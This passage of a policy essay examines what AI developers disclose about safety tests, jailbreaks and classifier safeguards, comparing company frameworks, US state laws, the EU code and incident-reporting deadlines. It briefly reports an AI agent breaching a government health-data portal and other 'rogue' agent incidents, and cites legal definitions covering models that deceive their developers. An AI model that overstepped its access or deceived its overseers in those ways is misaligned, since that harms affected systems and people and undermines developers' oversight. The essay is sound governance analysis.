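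A success rate of zero means little without the number of attempts. If testers make 300 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, and with only 30 attempts it could be almost 10%. The testers' skill also matters, because a method that works for the users GAO describes as ordinary is more worrying than one that takes an expert several months.

Average repair times can mislead if they cover only fixed jailbreaks. Suppose a developer fixes eight jailbreaks in five days each and leaves two open for 200 days. It could truthfully report a median of five days. It should also publish how many jailbreaks have stayed open for more than, say, 90 days. Attackers would learn from this that some weakness exists, but Anthropic has already said it expects people to keep finding jailbreaks, so the extra encouragement seems small.

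Anthropic has also published a detailed list of the cyber tasks that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block or allow. For instance, the classifiers should block requests for help with ransomware but allow requests for help installing security patches. Users can see from the list some of the requests that the classifiers may block by mistake, and security experts can use it to debate where the boundaries should be. Publishing the list also fits Kerckhoffs's principle. A list of requests that the classifiers are meant to block but often miss would be much more dangerous, and should go only to people who can help fix the classifiers.

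## What do company policies and laws let developers withhold?

A developer deciding what to publish about a test or a safeguard has to follow its own written policy and, increasingly, the law. Almost all of these rules call for openness but make exceptions for safety and commercial secrets. How much the public learns therefore depends on how broad the exceptions are and whether anyone outside the company can check how it uses them.

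### The Seoul exception

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to be open with the public about how they assess and manage severe risks. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, a company may still withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or reveal sensitive commercial information, "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should nevertheless give more detail to trusted parties such as governments, which is a form of tiered disclosure.

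It is unclear whether the proportionality wording applies to both reasons or only to commercial information. If it applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk would justify withholding a finding, and nearly every detailed finding about a dangerous capability adds a little risk. If it applies to both, a company has to weigh the added risk against the benefit to the public. The second reading seems more sensible, since the first would excuse companies from publishing almost anything important. Under either reading, the company that wants to withhold the information decides whether it may.

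The commitments are voluntary, and some companies have been slow to act on them. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 20 signatories but only 12 companies with a published safety policy.

### What four companies promise

Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models in Risk Reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in a version that took effect on 8 July, has one section on publishing and redacting these reports and another on outside reviewers and their access. Both sections seem to apply only to Risk Reports, so they probably did not limit what Anthropic could remove from METR's November assessment of the company's research speed.

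Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The trust also approves the choice of reviewers. This is a useful check because the trust can request a review when managers would prefer not to have one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

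In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings on dangerous capabilities with each frontier release. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) itself lets the company redact or summarise its results and safeguards where necessary, for example to protect safety or intellectual property.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, Microsoft promises to publish a model's capabilities and limitations, the relevant evaluations and a risk classification, while taking care to minimise information hazards and protect commercially sensitive information. The classification alone would tell readers fairly little. A "high" rating for weapons, as quoted by METR, can mean that the model helps an expert develop a novel threat or that it helps someone with moderate skills develop a known one. Governments might prepare for these two dangers quite differently.

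In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind's main promise about disclosure is to governments. If a model reaches one of the company's danger thresholds and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. This promise would not cover a model whose risks the company believes it has controlled, although outsiders might want to check that belief.

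OpenAI's and Microsoft's exceptions give reasons for withholding information but do not list the facts they cover. Staff therefore decide what is "necessary" after they know the result, and an alarming result may be inconvenient. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers are more specific because they assign items such as the general method and the participants' backgrounds to the public tier before anyone runs the test. A company could adopt a similar list and publish its reason for any departure from it.

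A company can also disclose more than its policy requires. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before. Like Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, this was an idea hazard that also gave defenders time to prepare. US state laws would not have required the announcement, because they require public reports only when a developer releases a model.

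### What the four sets of rules require

Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most disclosure duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. California passed the first law, SB 53, which is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it the following March. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the amendments replaced much of the original text with California's.

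Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first of these state laws to require independent audits.

The EU's code of practice is optional. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign it report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models.

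| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of it | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
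| What goes only to the regulator | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The same | The same | Incident reports and the full model report |
| Grounds for removing details from public documents | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, or compliance with other laws | The same | The same | Keeping safeguards and security effective, or protecting sensitive commercial information |
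| Must the developer explain a redaction? | Yes, as far as the reason for it allows | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, on the same terms | No |
| How long must it keep the full information? | Five years | Five years | Five years, but the audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years | At least ten years for detailed records of tests and safeguards |
| Who routinely sees the full information? | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | An auditor | The AI Office |

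The state laws require a redaction to be "necessary" for one of the permitted reasons, and they require the developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why. For example, a developer might write that it had removed the name of a pathogen to protect public safety. Readers would then know much more than if the developer had deleted the sentence without explanation, but the explanation can itself be an attention hazard. This is presumably why the laws let a developer explain less when a full explanation would defeat the purpose of the redaction.

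These duties cover redactions but not omissions. Large developers only have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so they can leave a dangerous or embarrassing detail out of the summary. This is arguably not a redaction, so the developer would not have to explain it.

All three states also limit withholding by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that knew of a serious gap in its safeguards would probably break the law by writing that it had found none, but probably not by writing "we continue to strengthen our safeguards."

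The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They exclude risk from information that people could find "in a substantially similar form" without an AI model. A developer could therefore argue that a model which only collects public facts about weapons creates no catastrophic risk. In its GPT-4 report, however, OpenAI treated help in finding obscure public information as one of the main dangers. The developer's argument would depend largely on whether facts scattered across a hundred papers are in "substantially similar form" to the same facts in one clear answer.

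### Who can check a redaction?

In California and New York, a developer keeps the information it has redacted, presumably so that investigators can ask for it later. The redaction rules do not require the developer to show it to anyone before then. An official who suspects that a developer has labeled an embarrassing test result a trade secret would first have to ask for the redacted information.

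The developer may also be allowed to discard this information while the model is still in use. New York State Senate records show that the original RAISE Act would have required developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The amended act, as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), requires only five years. For a model used for six years, the original rule would have preserved the protocol for eleven years.

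Illinois will let an auditor see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid notes or copies. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that contains the redaction rules, so it should be able to report that a redaction was unnecessary. The developer pays for the audit, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result.

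Unlike METR, an auditor in this system would have a legal right to see the documents. But the auditor would mainly judge whether a developer has followed the rules, and a developer can follow them while selling a dangerous model. State officials receive a redacted audit report, and the audit rules do not require the developer to give them an unredacted copy. Lawmakers evidently thought officials might obtain one, since the act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests.

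Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These fines are small for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, at most 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's sales. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent, but only if someone discovers the improper redaction.

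The EU code gives the regulator far more evidence. A developer that has signed it must give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the office agrees that it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report. The full report includes:

- a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold
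- all test results relevant to those risks, with the tasks, scoring and elicitation methods
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- a description of the safeguards and their limitations.

Random selection stops the developer from choosing only its most reassuring transcripts, but five samples may still miss dangerous answers. If one answer in ten were dangerous, five random samples would include at least one dangerous answer only about 41% of the time, compared with about 96% for 30 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should probably do so whenever a test covers weapons.

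The developer may redact the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it, not to protect trade secrets or public safety. This exception could matter a lot for American companies, since US export controls might prevent them from sending the most sensitive biological details to a European regulator. Those controls similarly hampered the sharing of the bird flu papers in 2012.

The public gets much less information under the EU code. A developer has to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and can skip it if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The code does not require the developer to mark or explain what it removed. Europeans therefore depend more than Californians on their regulator to notice a bad redaction, though their regulator is much better able to do so.

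### Do company promises become law?

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes and forbids it from misleading people about its compliance. A voluntary promise in the framework to publish test results may therefore become enforceable. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Companies have a reason to promise less in the document that the law covers. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework still describes internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements. OpenAI may have just wanted a clearer document for regulators, but keeping the two separate could also make its more ambitious promises harder to enforce.

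Without the legal duty to explain changes, developers could easily revise their voluntary policies quietly. Anthropic has published its many revisions. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February and had reached version 3.4 by early July. Frequent revision can be a sign of learning, but it makes it harder to know which promises applied when a developer tested a particular model.

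### One report under all four sets of rules

Suppose a large developer has an internal report containing four sensitive facts. The developer's model scored 62% on a biology test where experts scored 50%. The model gave its best advice about one named pathogen. A new training method caused much of the improvement. The classifier meant to block dangerous requests often misses those written in a certain way.

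| Fact | Public report in the three states | Public summary under the EU code | Report to the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | No strong ground for redaction, but the summary may give only a general result | No strong ground for removal, but a high-level description may be enough | Must include it |
| Pathogen's name | Removable for public safety or national security | No ground that clearly fits, but a high-level description need not include it | Must include it, unless national security law requires its removal |
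| Training method | Not required, and removable as a trade secret | Removable as sensitive commercial information | Must include at least a high-level description |
| Safeguard weakness | Removable for public safety, and perhaps for cybersecurity | Removable because publishing it would make the safeguard less effective | Must include the safeguard's limitations |

The developer would struggle to justify redacting the score. The score contains no information about how to build the model, and the Frontier Model Forum thinks publishing a model's accuracy is unlikely to add risk. But the developer could withhold the score without a redaction by writing only that the model "performed at or above expert level". That would be accurate, but readers would not learn whether the model beat the experts by one percentage point or by 30.

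The pathogen's name is the clearest information hazard of the four, and the state laws deal with it sensibly. The EU code has no general exception for public safety. A developer would have to stretch the code's wording to argue that naming the pathogen would make its safeguards less effective by telling attackers which requests to try. But the developer would probably leave the name out of its summary without needing an exception.

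The training method is harder to classify. If it improves every kind of scientific reasoning, the developer's reason for secrecy is mainly commercial, but if it specifically improves knowledge of pathogens, publishing it could help someone misuse another model. The state laws allow redaction on either ground. The developer should give the real reason, because biologists should scrutinize a public safety claim but don't need to scrutinize a trade secret claim.

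None of the three states requires a developer to restore a redacted passage after fixing the safeguard weakness the passage described. When explaining the redaction, the developer could at least give a date for reviewing it.

By using all these options, the developer could limit its published report to saying that the model performed at expert level or better on biology tests and that the developer had applied strong safeguards. Officials in California and New York would not routinely see any of the four facts. An Illinois auditor could see what the developer had redacted, and would have a strong case for seeing the underlying test results too. The AI Office would get at least an outline of all four facts, unless national security law prevented it.

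### How quickly must developers report incidents?

Withholding a fact for a few months can do as much damage as withholding it forever if someone needed it right away. All four sets of rules therefore include deadlines for reporting serious incidents to a regulator.

| | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
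| New York | 72 hours | The same | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe it has |
| Illinois | 72 hours | The same | When the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| EU code | 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights, and 10 days for a death | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

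Every reporting deadline depends on when the developer knows enough to report, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time. New York and Illinois limit this by counting from when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, so a manager cannot postpone the deadline by delaying a formal finding. The EU code covers suspected links between a model and the harm, and requires updates at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident.

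OpenAI took at least nine weeks to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June 2026, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

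None of these deadlines would clearly have helped Australia. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force, and it defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as one involving death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A data breach with minor effects would probably not qualify unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in that way. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would make no difference.

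The EU code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches comes closer to applying, although people could disagree about whether this breach was serious enough. Even if it was, OpenAI would have reported to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities under EU rules. These rules do not create a general duty to tell a foreign government that an AI agent has broken into its systems.

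Information hazards gave OpenAI little reason to wait, because it could have told the Australian government privately. The people running the portal needed the details to find out what the agent had reached and to close the gap. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, they would have heard first. It might have been reasonable to tell the public later, while they made repairs. An international rule could require developers to notify the owner of an affected system within, say, 72 hours, whatever the scale of the harm.

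OpenAI later published other incidents, and by 16 October it had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The disclosures are welcome, but if they had come sooner, companies using similar agents could have learned from them over the summer.

### When the government keeps the secret

The public does not see the incident reports that developers send to the states, because all three laws exempt them from public-records requests. State officials will instead publish yearly reports that combine and anonymize the information, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Confidentiality may encourage developers to report candidly. But so few companies train models of this size that readers could often guess which one had an incident, and officials may therefore remove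 even more detail.

The US federal government also has a system for examining models before release, and has been more secretive about it. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in practice the government has considerable power over releases. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 that month, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this arrangement amounts to licensing.

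By early November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials have good reasons to hide some things, such as test questions about weapons or weaknesses the developer has not fixed. Those reasons do not apply to the basic rules, because an attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing which agency runs the tests, how long it usually has a model, or who can ask for a delay.

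Secrecy about the rules also makes the government's tests less reassuring, because readers cannot tell how thorough the tests were, or whether officials approved of a release or merely failed to stop it. The secrecy also hurts any developer that the government treats unfairly, because outsiders cannot compare its case with those of its competitors.

Federal secrecy could also reduce what developers publish under state law. If officials asked a company to keep the results of a joint test confidential, the company could cite US national security to justify redacting them from its California disclosures. It would have to describe the redaction, but only as far as that concern allowed. The public might then learn that a detail was missing but not whether the company or the government had wanted to hide it.

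The administration could publish a short record for each model it examines, listing the dates of access, the general kinds of test, the body that ran them, and whether officials asked for changes or a delay. It could keep hazardous results confidential. Congress could receive the full version in private, so that legislators could judge both the government's and the companies' use of secrecy.
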